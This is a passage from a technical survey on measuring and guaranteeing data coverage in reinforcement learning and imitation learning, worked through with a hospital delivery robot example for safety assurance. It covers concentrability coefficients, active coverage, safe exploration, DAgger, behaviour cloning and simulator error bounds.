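Coverage also has a mixed record at finding failures. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a program that searches for situations in which a trained policy fails. To increase coverage, the program favours tests whose sequence of states is unlike earlier ones. They compared it with a version that ignores coverage on seven tasks, including simulated driving and aircraft collision avoidance. With the same number of tests, the version without coverage found at least as many failures on every task, and 175% more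 on collision avoidance. When they repaired several bugs in the original program and ran it on four tasks, coverage helped only on the driving task.

Those studies measure the coverage of single rollouts or of tests. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied the coverage of training. They trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks with five levels of variation in physical properties such as mass and friction, from a single fixed setting to an extensive range. Some test conditions lay outside the narrow ranges but inside the wide ones. Wider ranges could help all three algorithms, depending on the task, the algorithm, the range and the test. A developer can therefore reasonably require training to include the operating conditions, but still has to show separately that the resulting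 policy works in them.

### How well the data represents a target policy

Suppose a target policy visits some state with probability 0.05 at each step, but the state appears at each step of the logged data with probability 0.001. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.001 = 50. Over 10,000 steps, the log would contain about 10 visits to the state and the target policy would make about 500. Collecting 500 visits the way the log was collected would take about 500,000 steps.

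The concentrability coefficient is the largest such ratio over all combinations of state and action. If μ(s, a) is the share of the data that a combination makes up, then

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

In the example the coefficient is at least 50, and higher if the data represents some other state even less well. Steier (2025) explains in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that, in theorems about learning from a fixed data set, a larger coefficient means the learner needs more data for the same accuracy. If the target policy visits something that the data never contains, the coefficient is infinite. More data of the same kind then cannot guarantee an improved policy unless the developers add assumptions, for instance that the unseen corridor resembles the one the robot knows.

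The hospital robot's log from late in training has a coefficient of 20 for a policy that always turns right, because that policy spends 50% of its steps driving past the kitchen and such steps make up 2.5% of the data. The coefficient is 1 for the policy that produced the log.

A full training log usually represents the finished policy fairly well. If a fraction f of the log comes from the final version, each combination's share of the log is at least f times its share under that version. The coefficient is therefore at most 1/f, or 10 if a tenth of the log comes from the final version. This bound is only useful if operating conditions match those in training. If a door is locked on a Sunday, for example, the robot's occupancy distribution changes even though its policy does not.

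Coverability is about whether good data is possible at all. It is the smallest coefficient that a single data distribution could achieve against every policy in a chosen class:

C_cov = min over μ of max over π of C(π), where C(π) depends on the data distribution μ.

For the hospital robot, coverability is 2, because the best data set spends a quarter of its steps on each of the four combinations and no policy spends more than half its steps on any of them. The untrained robot was already collecting this data set. If the junction led to 100 corridors, coverability would be 100, because one data set would have to divide its steps among all of them.

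Li's thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats conditions of this kind as properties of the environment and the class of policies, not of any data a team has collected. Low coverability means that a good data set exists, but the learner may be unable to find it efficiently. Li proves that in some environments with constant coverability, a learner that knows only which class of policies to search needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with episode length, even if it can reset the simulator.

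Effective sample size is a more practical proxy because analysts can calculate it from the log. The survey statisticians' version corrects for correlated readings, while this one corrects for a mismatch between policies. Each rollout receives a weight w, which is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The log is then worth about

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

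rollouts from the target policy. Take 100 trips of the hospital robot, 95 to the left and 5 to the right, and a target policy that turns each way half the time. The left trips have a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and the right trips a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. The 100 trips are worth 19. For a target policy that always turns right they are worth 5, which is the number of right turns in the log.

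Over long episodes the weights multiply, and the effective sample size can collapse. Suppose each episode contains 50 independent choices between left and right. The old policy chose left 65% of the time, and the target policy chooses each side equally often. The policies are not very different, but 10,000 recorded episodes have an effective sample size of only about 90.

The formula can also badly overestimate coverage. If the old policy always turned left, every trip has a weight of 0.5, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 100 even though the log contains no trips down the right-hand corridor. The average weight reveals the problem, because it should be about 1 but is 0.5 here, since the log is missing half of what the target policy does.

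### Whether a model can produce good responses

A language model can write so many responses that counting how often each one appears is pointless. Developers care more about whether a good response will turn up in a reasonable number of attempts. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring rule picks the best, so the method fails if none of them is good.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure for this in *The Coverage Principle*, which appeared in October 2025. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from a target distribution π is at least N times rarer under the model π̂:

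Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N],

where x is a prompt and y is a response drawn from π. Despite the name, a lower value is better. If the target distribution gives a certain proof a probability of 0.2 and the model gives it 0.002, the ratio is 100. The proof counts against the model at N = 50 but not at N = 200, when the model has enough attempts to have a fair chance of writing it. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

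Developers more often monitor the average loss, or cross-entropy, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the responses in its training data. Subtracting the part of the loss that no model could avoid leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π̂). The coverage profile describes the tail of the same quantity by measuring how often π/π̂ is very large. The average can improve while the tail gets worse if the model becomes slightly better at common responses but assigns much less probability to rare ones.

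Chen and colleagues produced this effect in a graph-reasoning task. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, read a list of connections and had to write a path from a start node to a target node through eight intermediate layers. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data always contained one of them, chosen by a rule. The rule for 90% of the graphs was the opposite of the rule for the other 10%. A hidden feature distinguished the two groups, but it was too difficult for the model to learn.

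The researchers first trained the model on a broader mixture of graphs and then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture. The KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning. The coverage profile improved at first and then deteriorated, as the model got better on the common class and worse on the rare one. Both measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well when N was small, but the coverage profile was the better predictor when N was large. At large N, the version with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one to choose.

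A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. In it, a model cannot tell the classes apart and always writes one of the two rule-based paths. If it chooses each path half the time, its average loss is 0.69, and eight attempts include the right path 99.6% of the time. If it writes the common class's path 90% of the time, the loss falls to 0.33, but success in eight attempts falls to 95.7%. For a graph in the rare class, the right path is then ten times less likely under the model than in the target distribution, so eight attempts often miss it.

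Average loss has another disadvantage for long responses because it adds up over every token. A high total may come from a few prompts on which the model does very badly, even if it does well on the rest. Chen and colleagues trained models on graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers, and found that the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the length of the path, while the coverage profile did not.

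The experiments used small models on tasks that the researchers designed to separate the two measures, so they show that loss can mislead, but not how often it does in large language models. The distinction matters for generated training data because a model can receive a reward only for a response it samples.

### What teams cannot measure

The most interesting target for a concentrability coefficient would be the optimal policy, but nobody knows how often it visits each state until training has found it. A team can substitute the best policy so far or a human operator, but the resulting coefficient gives no information about states that only a better policy would reach. In the hospital, those states might lie along a shortcut through the laundry that neither the robot nor its human drivers ever tried.

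*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on a policy's error on a new task, based on the distance between that task and the nearest training task. This distance can't be computed directly, so the experiments use a substitute based on hand-written task descriptions. How well the substitute works depends on whether the descriptions include the properties that matter.

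The coverage profile is generally impossible to estimate because it requires the probability of each response under the target distribution. A team with a collection of good answers written by people doesn't know how probable each one was. Chen and colleagues could calculate the profile for their graphs because they had built the target distribution. Developers can also calculate it when they train a model to imitate another model whose probabilities they can read.

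For other cases, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between candidate versions of a model. For each pair, the developers count how many held-out responses are at least N times more probable under one version than under the other. They then choose the version whose worst result against any rival is best. In the graph task, this method selected better versions than choosing the lowest KL divergence did. But because the comparison is relative, it will not show when every candidate gives a good response almost no probability.

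Every count also depends on how the analyst groups states. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) reports the percentage of cells that a ball visits in a maze, and counts two states with the same position but different speeds as one. Ignoring speed is sensible if the aim is to reach every part of the maze, but ignoring a variable in hospital data could be dangerous.

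Suppose an analyst divides the kitchen corridor into 20 cells and finds that the robot has visited all of them, so coverage is 100%. The simulator included wet floors only early in training, when the robot still drove slowly. By the time the robot had learned to drive fast, the floors were always dry. The log therefore contains no fast driving on a wet floor, which is when the robot may be unable to stop for a cook who steps out of the kitchen.

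Adding two speeds and two floor conditions to the grid gives 80 combinations. The robot has visited 60 of them, so coverage drops to 75%. Pairwise coverage is still 98.8%, because the log contains 83 of the 84 possible pairs of values. The missing pair, a fast robot on a wet floor, is the hazard, but it has the same weight in the percentage as a slow robot in the eleventh cell.

Coarse grouping can also make the concentrability coefficient look lower than it is, because merging groups can lower the largest ratio but never raise it. If the finished robot drives fast on wet floors, its true coefficient is infinite, but an analyst who groups states by position alone may calculate a value close to 1.

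Finer groups would reveal more gaps, but with enough divisions nearly every cell is empty and the analyst cannot tell a dangerous gap from a harmless one. The analyst should therefore choose groups starting from the hazard analysis. If braking distance is a known hazard, the grid should combine speed with floor condition, and the completeness requirement should set a minimum number of visits for fast driving on a wet floor.

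## Guarantees that exploration collects enough data

A team that sets a data requirement, such as "at least 100 visits to fast driving on a wet floor", also has to know whether exploration will meet it and how long that will take. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) studies this problem under the name active coverage. Active coverage is the closest formal counterpart to a data requirement in the York sense.

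### Minimum counts

The team sets a target c_h(s, a) for every state s, action a and stage h, where the stage is the number of the step within the episode. The target is the smallest number of times the log must contain that combination, and it can be zero. An exploration algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it stops with

n_h(s, a) ≥ c_h(s, a) for every h, s and a,

where n_h(s, a) is the number of recorded visits and δ is a small failure probability, such as 0.05. The probability only concerns whether exploration will succeed. Afterwards anyone can count the visits in the log, so a safety case does not need the theorem to show that the log meets its targets.

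The theory does not specify c, but the team can derive it from the hazard analysis. Suppose the robot must not skid more than once in 1,000 fast drives on a wet floor. About 3,000 visits without a skid would rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. The outcomes of these visits can be treated as independent, even though the learner decided when to make them, if the state includes everything that affects skidding and the environment does not change.

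Al-Marjani and colleagues prove that the expected number of episodes is at least (1 − δ) · φ*(c), where

φ*(c) = inf over ρ of max over (h, s, a) of c_h(s, a) / ρ_h(s, a).

Here ρ is an occupancy distribution that some policy can produce, calculated separately for each stage, and the maximum covers only combinations with a target above zero. A policy that reaches a combination in a fraction ρ of episodes needs c/ρ episodes on average to collect c samples of it. The slowest target determines the total, and the infimum is the lowest total that any way of exploring can approach. The bound applies even to an explorer that already knows how the environment responds to every action.

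Suppose the hospital robot can reach the laundry only by making ten correct left-or-right choices in a row, and the team wants 100 samples from there. A robot that turns at random succeeds in one trip out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so it needs 102,400 trips on average, while a robot that knows the way needs only 100. An eleventh choice would double the number of trips the random robot needs, but the other robot would still need 100. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, observed that essentially all the standard algorithms used in practice explored by simple randomisation or a variant of it.

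How much directed exploration helps depends on which samples the team needs. If the choices lead to 1,024 different rooms and the team wants 100 samples from each, every robot needs at least 102,400 trips, because each trip ends in one room. Random turning would need about 147,000 trips to fill every quota with 95% probability, only about 1.4 times the minimum. Directed exploration helps most when the team needs samples from only a few states that are hard to reach.

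### An explorer and an adversary

Al-Marjani and colleagues propose CovGame, an exploration algorithm that works as a game between two learning algorithms, an adversary and an explorer. Before each episode, the adversary divides a total reward of 1 among the combinations that still matter, giving most to those with the fewest visits. The explorer then chooses a policy to collect as much of this reward as it can. The robot runs one episode, CovGame updates the counts, and the adversary moves reward away from the combinations the robot just visited. The game stops when the log meets every target. The adversary corresponds to the maximum in φ*(c), because it picks out the target that is hardest to meet, and the explorer corresponds to the infimum.

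Some targets may be much larger than others, so CovGame starts with all of them and drops the small ones in stages. It first drops those up to twice the smallest target, then those up to four times the smallest, and so on.

The explorer does not know where its actions lead, so it estimates this from the log and is optimistic about actions it has rarely tried. In the laundry example, the adversary puts all the reward on the laundry. An untested turn might lead there, so the robot tries it, and its estimate for that turn falls if the turn proves wrong. If the robot could assume that each turn always leads to the same place, it would find the way after at most ten failed trips. CovGame allows for a turn leading to different places by chance, so it repeats a turn several times before giving up on it.

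With probability at least 1 − δ, CovGame finishes within 64 · m · φ*(c) episodes plus some extra episodes for learning, where m is the number of doublings between the smallest and largest targets, or 1 if that is larger. The number of extra episodes grows only logarithmically with the size of the targets. For large enough targets it is negligible, and the total is within constant and logarithmic factors of what the best possible explorer needs.

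These constants are too large for the guarantee to help a team plan how many trips to run. One factor in the learning term is 65,536. For the laundry example with two states at each stage (on the route or off it), two actions and δ = 0.05, the published formulas guarantee completion within about 3 trillion trips, while random turning takes about 100,000. CovGame would probably finish far sooner than that, because the constants come from the proof and do not predict its actual speed. But a team could not cite the theorem as evidence that its exploration will finish in time.

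*From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) lets developers weight each combination by importance and set a single parameter to choose between average and worst-case coverage. At low values, the explorer aims for good coverage on average. As the value rises, the explorer increasingly concentrates on the combination with the poorest coverage for its weight, and in the limit the objective has the same form as φ*(c), with weights in place of counts. A safety argument needs the worst-case end of this range, because average coverage can be good even when a hazard has very few visits. The published algorithm assumes a finite number of states and known transition probabilities (the chances that an action leads from one state to another), but teams often explore because they don't know those probabilities.

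### Data for a reward that nobody has chosen yet

Developers usually want a good policy rather than a full set of counts. A guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy earns within ε of the best possible expected total reward after a stated number of episodes. As Steier reports, the number required for a finite environment is of the order

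S · A · H³ / ε²,

for S states, A actions, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and an error of 1, this is 1,000 × 10 × 8,000 = 80 million episodes, before constants and logarithms. A real robot making one trip a minute would take about 150 years. A simulator running 10,000 episodes a second would take a little over two hours.

This rate assumes that the developers fix the reward before exploration. Under AMLAS-RL, the reward comes one stage after the data argument, and developers may change it later. Jin and colleagues avoid this assumption with what they call reward-free exploration, in which the learner first explores without any reward. Someone then specifies a reward, possibly after looking at the data, and the learner must compute a near-optimal policy without collecting more data.

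For each state and stage, Jin and colleagues' algorithm trains policies to reach that state at that stage, using an artificial reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random and records an episode. It uses these episodes to estimate the transition probabilities, which are enough to plan for any reward.

Collecting enough data for every possible reward requires many more episodes. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, give a rate of S²AH³/ε², which is 80 billion episodes in the example, or about three months on the same simulator. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order of growth when the permitted error is small (at most 0.2 for episodes of 20 steps).

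An AMLAS-RL team may be choosing among only, say, twenty collision penalties. If the developers list a limited set of possible rewards beforehand, the leading term in Ridel and Cohen's bound falls back to 80 million episodes at an error of 1. But the bound's second term, of order S²AH⁴/ε, is 1.6 trillion episodes at that error, and it exceeds the first unless the error is below 1/20,000. Listing the candidate rewards should still help, but this theorem does not guarantee that 80 million episodes will be enough at an error of 1.

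Jin and colleagues ignore any state that no policy can reach with probability above a set threshold. In the example, the threshold is ε/(2SH²), or one episode in 800,000. Even if every state fell below the threshold at every stage, the expected loss from ignoring them would be at most 1,000 × 20 × 20 / 800,000 = 0.5, half of the permitted error.

Leaving out rare events is reasonable when the goal is a high delivery score, but not in a safety case. A patient might collapse in front of the robot once in a million trips, whatever the robot does. A large fleet would encounter this, yet the theory would allow its training data to contain no example of it. Developers can fix this by starting some simulator episodes with the patient already on the floor.

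### When there are too many states to count

All the rates so far assume a finite list of states, and usually a short one. The delivery vehicle, with its 48 sensor readings, has far too many states. Its developers can group similar states, but the result of an action may then depend on details that the groups leave out, and the theorems no longer apply.

The environment must also stay the same from one episode to the next. A hospital that locks a door on Sundays violates this unless the state includes the day. Adding a variable for "Sunday or not" doubles the number of states, which doubles the rate for a single reward and quadruples the rate for reward-free exploration.

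CovGame also assumes each state is reachable by some policy. If a target includes an unreachable combination, the algorithm never stops. Al-Marjani and colleagues describe a version that first estimates how reachable each state is and drops those that seem unreachable. A reviewer should see the list of dropped states, because the log may contain no data on them.

Deep reinforcement learning handles large state spaces by using a neural network to generalise from visited states to similar ones. The corresponding theorems rely on assumptions about the network instead of the number of states. One assumption is realisability, which means that the network can represent the true value of each action (the total reward that will follow it). Many theorems also require Bellman completeness (unrelated to completeness in the York sense), which means that if the network can represent an estimate, it can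 also represent the result of the learner's update to that estimate. Steier notes that developers can rarely verify this in advance, and recommends treating a deep network as possibly unable to represent the true values.

The number of episodes that reward-free exploration needs can depend heavily on what is assumed to be linear in known features. If the transition probabilities are linear, Steier reports, it depends on the number of features, not the number of states. If only the values of the best policy are linear, it can grow exponentially with episode length, according to *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021).

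Even with good coverage, learning from a fixed data set requires other assumptions. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, lists which combinations of assumptions make it feasible. Realisability for every policy, together with data that represents every policy well, is enough if the data consists of complete rollouts, but not if it consists of separately drawn steps. Developers therefore have a reason to store whole rollouts. Che also points out that data representing every policy is hard to obtain. In Go, almost every position is reachable under some policy, so the data requirement grows with the number of positions.

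Some large environments are simpler than they look. Steier's example is a robot arm whose camera produces millions of pixels, although its task depends on perhaps twenty quantities. If each image reveals which of m hidden states the arm is in, the number of episodes needed depends on m and not on the number of possible images. The developers would have to show that the images do reveal the hidden state, which would not be true if a wet floor and a shadow looked the same on camera.

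Li shows that in environments where states rarely repeat, the amount of data a learner needs depends partly on how it can use the simulator. If the learner can request a sample from any state and action, a single property of the class of policies determines how many samples it needs in the worst case, but that property is not enough to guarantee efficient learning if every episode must begin at the start. A training plan should therefore record which resets the simulator allows and how many episodes the developers will run.

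Recent experiments on reward-free exploration provide little evidence that it works at scale. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* uses mazes that have only four actions and were built to diagnose particular failures of exploration. A team using deep reinforcement learning can still explore until its log meets minimum counts for groups of states, but no theorem connects these counts to the policy's quality.

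### What safety limits leave out

A team can't let a physical robot drive into a cook 100 times to collect samples. Safe exploration requires every policy used during training to be safe, not only the final one, as *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains. The infimum in the formula for φ*(c) then covers only the permitted policies. The minimum number of episodes therefore stays the same or rises, and it becomes infinite if no permitted policy reaches a combination the team requires.

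The algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) shows how the gaps arise. It maintains a pessimistic set of states that are safe with high confidence and a larger optimistic set of states that might be safe. The robot moves only within the pessimistic set, and its observations there may allow the algorithm to add more states to that set. The algorithm discards states outside the optimistic set as probably unsafe. The log will therefore contain plenty of data from well inside the safe region but none from beyond its edge.

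A learner that explores safely may also never discover some safe behaviour. A robot might be safe if it stays at the bottom of a ramp and safe if it takes the ramp at full speed, but roll backwards at half speed. If it can only increase its speed gradually, it will never discover that full speed works. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its guarantee, which covers only policies connected to the initial safe ones by a continuous path of safe policies. The guarantee also requires a model with a known error bound, and at least one policy that is safe under every version of the environment the bound allows.

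Their method draws several plausible models of the environment and accepts a policy only if it meets the safety limit in all of them. They tested a version of it on a remote-controlled race car that had to get round a pile of tyres, starting from a data set of real drives. Over three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit. A variant that relied on the average prediction scored worse on collisions during training. These results are good evidence that a robot can improve safely from a sound starting point, but they did not measure how much of the environment the car had covered.

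Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) appear to contradict all this in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*. Their learner starts with a policy known to be safe and keeps the expected cost of every episode below a limit. They prove that it can still collect data good enough for any later reward, and that the number of episodes rises only by a constant factor. This factor grows with one over the square of the safety margin, which is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy. On a scale where the highest possible cost is 1, a margin of 0.1 multiplies the number of episodes by 100.

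The disagreement is about what "safe" means. A limit on expected cost allows occasional visits to dangerous states. Suppose the limit is one collision per 100 trips, the safe policy never collides, and a risky route ends in a collision half the time. The robot can then take the risky route on 2% of its trips. Collecting 100 samples from that route takes 5,000 trips and causes about 50 collisions. Taking the route 100 times in a row would cause the same number, so the limit spreads the collisions out without preventing any. That may be acceptable if the robot bumps into a foam barrier, but not if it hits people.

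If a robot must never enter dangerous states, the log from the physical robot will contain no data from them. The safety case should name these states. For each one, the team can either show that something other than the policy, such as a speed limiter, keeps the robot out, or collect the data in a simulator and argue that the simulator is accurate in that state.

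## Distribution shift as the policy changes

A minimum visit count gives every visit equal weight, whichever version of the policy made it. Suppose the hospital robot's log contains the required 3,000 fast drives on a wet floor, but nearly all date from the first week of training. By the end of training, the robot takes a different path down the corridor and brakes later. The log meets its target but contains little information about the drives the robot will make after release.

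### Which distributions to compare

If training used policies π₁ to π_N for equal numbers of rollouts, the distribution of the log is the average of theirs:

μ(s, a) = (1/N) · Σ d_πᵢ(s, a), summed over i = 1, …, N.

The deployed robot works in a real hospital and follows only the last policy. Total variation distance is a simple measure of the gap between two distributions. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

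The untrained robot's four shares were all 0.25, and the trained robot's are 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, so the distance between them is 0.45. If half the log comes from each, the distance between the log and the trained robot is 0.225. On Sundays, when every trip goes past the kitchen, the distance from the log rises to 0.725. An assurance argument needs four comparisons of this kind:

| Compare | With | A large difference suggests that |
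|---|---|---|
| Early rollouts | Late rollouts | much of the log records behaviour that training has since removed |
| New rollouts of the final policy | The whole training log | the policy will work where it has little data |
| Simulated runs of the final policy | Real runs of the same policy | the simulator's data is inaccurate or not relevant |
| Training environments | Environments kept out of training | training scores are a poor guide to performance after release |

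The final policy needs new rollouts because training rollouts usually include random exploratory actions that developers switch off at release. The log can lack a hazard even when the distance between the two state distributions is small, just as it can when the coverage percentage is high. If fast driving on wet floors makes up 0.1% of the robot's steps, the log could contain no examples of it and the distance could still be only 0.001. The importance weights used to calculate the effective sample size can sometimes also correct an estimate made from old rollouts, but not if the log lacks the states involved.

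### How small errors compound

Imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert, shows most clearly why these gaps matter. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, in which developers record an expert and train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The data is fixed, so a team could inspect it using the York approach.

Suppose a human drives the robot by remote control on trips of T = 100 steps, and the trained policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε = 0.01 of the states that the human visited. One mistake can take the robot somewhere the human never went, and in the worst case every later action is then wrong too. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the trip is at most Tε, and that mistake affects at most T steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

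Tε × T = T²ε = 100² × 0.01 = 100.

This bound, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) took from earlier work, allows a mistake at every one of the trip's 100 steps. Actual examples are somewhat less extreme. A robot that errs with probability 1% at each step and never recovers averages about 37 mistakes per trip. On a ten-step trip it would average only about 0.5, so a trip ten times as long has about 70 times as many mistakes.

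### Labels for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert drives first, and the developers train a policy on the recording. They then let that policy drive while the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action. The developers add these labeled states to the data, retrain on everything and repeat. Finally, they keep the version that performs best in validation.

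If a policy errs in ε = 1% of the states it visits itself, it makes 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake on average over a trip of T = 100 steps. Mistakes don't compound beyond this, because the 1% already includes the states that earlier mistakes lead to. For other costs, such as lateness, let u be the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues imagine the policy controlling the first t steps and the expert the rest, then increase t one step at a time. Each increase adds at most u when the policy's action differs from the expert's, so the total extra cost is at most uTε, which is 1 when u = 1. If a wrong turn can send the robot down a flight of stairs and ruin the whole trip, u is about 100 and the bound returns to 100.

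DAgger reaches such a policy only under further conditions. The expert has to label odd situations correctly. The theory requires a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl), which neural networks generally lack. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited rollouts in each round, and the guarantee covers the best version, which may not be the last. The relevant ε also changes, to the lowest error a single policy can achieve on the states visited by all the versions. If that error is 3%, the expected cost with u = 1 is about 3.

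DAgger is the strongest case for learner-generated data. An expert's recordings show how to continue a trip that is going well, whereas the learner's rollouts contain the situations that its mistakes create. Adding these rollouts makes the data more relevant to the system that developers will release. However, DAgger takes only the states from the learner. The expert still labels them, so the result does not justify a learner that also grades itself.

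The experiments support the argument. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned controller often got stuck against one. The controllers from DAgger's early rounds also got stuck, which filled the log with repeated scenes. Letting the expert take some of the actions in those rounds raised the average distance travelled slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,200 long.

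Language models that work through a task over many turns face the same problem. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that such a model's input includes its whole history, so an early mistake can affect later turns even after the model has repaired the code. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, had a stronger model label every turn and take a shrinking share of the turns itself. Their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative. But that alternative also trained on the student's own states, so the margin mainly reflects other differences, such as the teacher's help during rollouts. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, the models solved one and three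 more tasks than the best alternative.

### When demonstrations are enough

On trips of 100 steps, an error rate of 1% can mean that mistakes are spread over 63% of trips, or that 1% of trips go wrong from start to finish. In the second case, the learner goes wrong on only one step per trip on average. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, used this difference to show that cloning can often avoid the quadratic penalty.

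They consider the probability ρ that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a trip. The two visit the same states until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them is driving, and the extra cost is at most Tρ. Training with the logarithmic loss, which is already standard, limits ρ directly. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the extra cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

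8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward. For a million policies, δ = 0.05 and R = 100, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee an extra cost of at most 1.

The older bound is still correct for a given ε, but the newer result revises the estimate of how quickly demonstrations can rule out mistakes spread across many trips. It requires a deterministic expert and a policy class that includes an exact copy of the expert. The class's complexity also must not grow with trip length, as is usual when one network handles every step. Under these conditions, no interactive method can do better across all policy classes. If the class contains no exact copy, the remaining error can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, so the policy class in their experiments included an exact copy by design. Longer runs did not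 significantly increase the loss in a simulated walking task or an Atari game.

Robots often choose continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and can then do much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, cloning errors can grow exponentially with task length, and that longer demonstrations do not help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that Foster and colleagues' analysis requires the learner to match the expert more closely than is feasible in continuous control. The walking task had continuous actions but showed no such growth, so errors do not always grow exponentially in this setting.

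Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give a practical way to judge whether demonstrations will suffice. Their example is a car that learns to brake whenever it braked a moment earlier. That rule predicts a human driver's actions very well, but a car that brakes by mistake will keep braking. They divide problems into three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert, and more demonstrations solve the problem.
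- In the "Goldilocks" regime, an exact copy is impossible, but no state is more than C times as common under the learner as under the expert. Error on the learner's states is then at most Cε, so the extra cost is at most uTCε. With u = 1 and C = 5, that is 5 in the example. A simulator and the stored demonstrations can remove the factor C without further help from the expert, if certain assumptions hold.
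- In the hard regime, the learner reaches states that the expert never visited, and the expert must label them.

C is a version of the concentrability coefficient that considers only states. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but they found that popular benchmarks fall in the easy regime. So a developer who cites good benchmark results for cloning still has to show that C is finite for the real robot.

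### Simulator errors over a long run

A policy that visits the right states in a simulator may visit different ones in reality. Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulator's next-state probabilities are within a total variation distance of 1% of the real ones. We can then pair simulated and real runs that start in the same state so that, at each step, a pair that has matched so far has at least a 0.99 probability of matching again. The probability that a pair matches for all 100 steps is then at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

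Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, turn this into a limit on how wrong a predicted reward can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the simulator gets them exactly right and the mismatch per step is q, the error over H steps is at most

H − (1 − (1 − q)ᴴ) / q.

For q = 0.01, the bound is 0.44 over 10 steps and 36.6 over 100. An older version gives 49.5 over 100 steps. The gap between predicted and real reward can reach the bound, for example if the real floor disables the robot with probability 1% at each step and the simulator omits this. Over 100 steps, the simulator predicts a reward of 100, but the robot earns about 63. A policy that is optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, or 73.

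*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler bound, min(1, Hq), on the distance between simulated and real states after H steps. When q is 1% and H is 100, the bound equals 1, so it doesn't guarantee any overlap between the simulated and real states. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), no proof can tighten the general bound, so improvements must come from how developers train the simulator.

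The delivery vehicle's developers assumed a perfect simulator. For this argument to guarantee a simulated success rate within five percentage points of the real one over 250 steps, the simulator could differ from reality on only about one step in 4,900. Total variation is even stricter for physical motion. A slightly wrong friction value puts the simulated vehicle a millimetre from the real one, and under total variation these are entirely different states. Engineers would need a distance measure that counts nearby positions as similar, and evidence that small differences stay small.

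Accuracy on old data is also not enough, because the policy changes during training. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound with two terms, one for the simulator's error on the data used to build it and one for the difference between the policy that collected this data and the policy being evaluated. A simulator fitted to cautious driving may stop being accurate once training produces a fast driver. The team should therefore compare the simulator with real runs again for the final policy, especially in manoeuvres that earlier versions never attempted.

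### New environments

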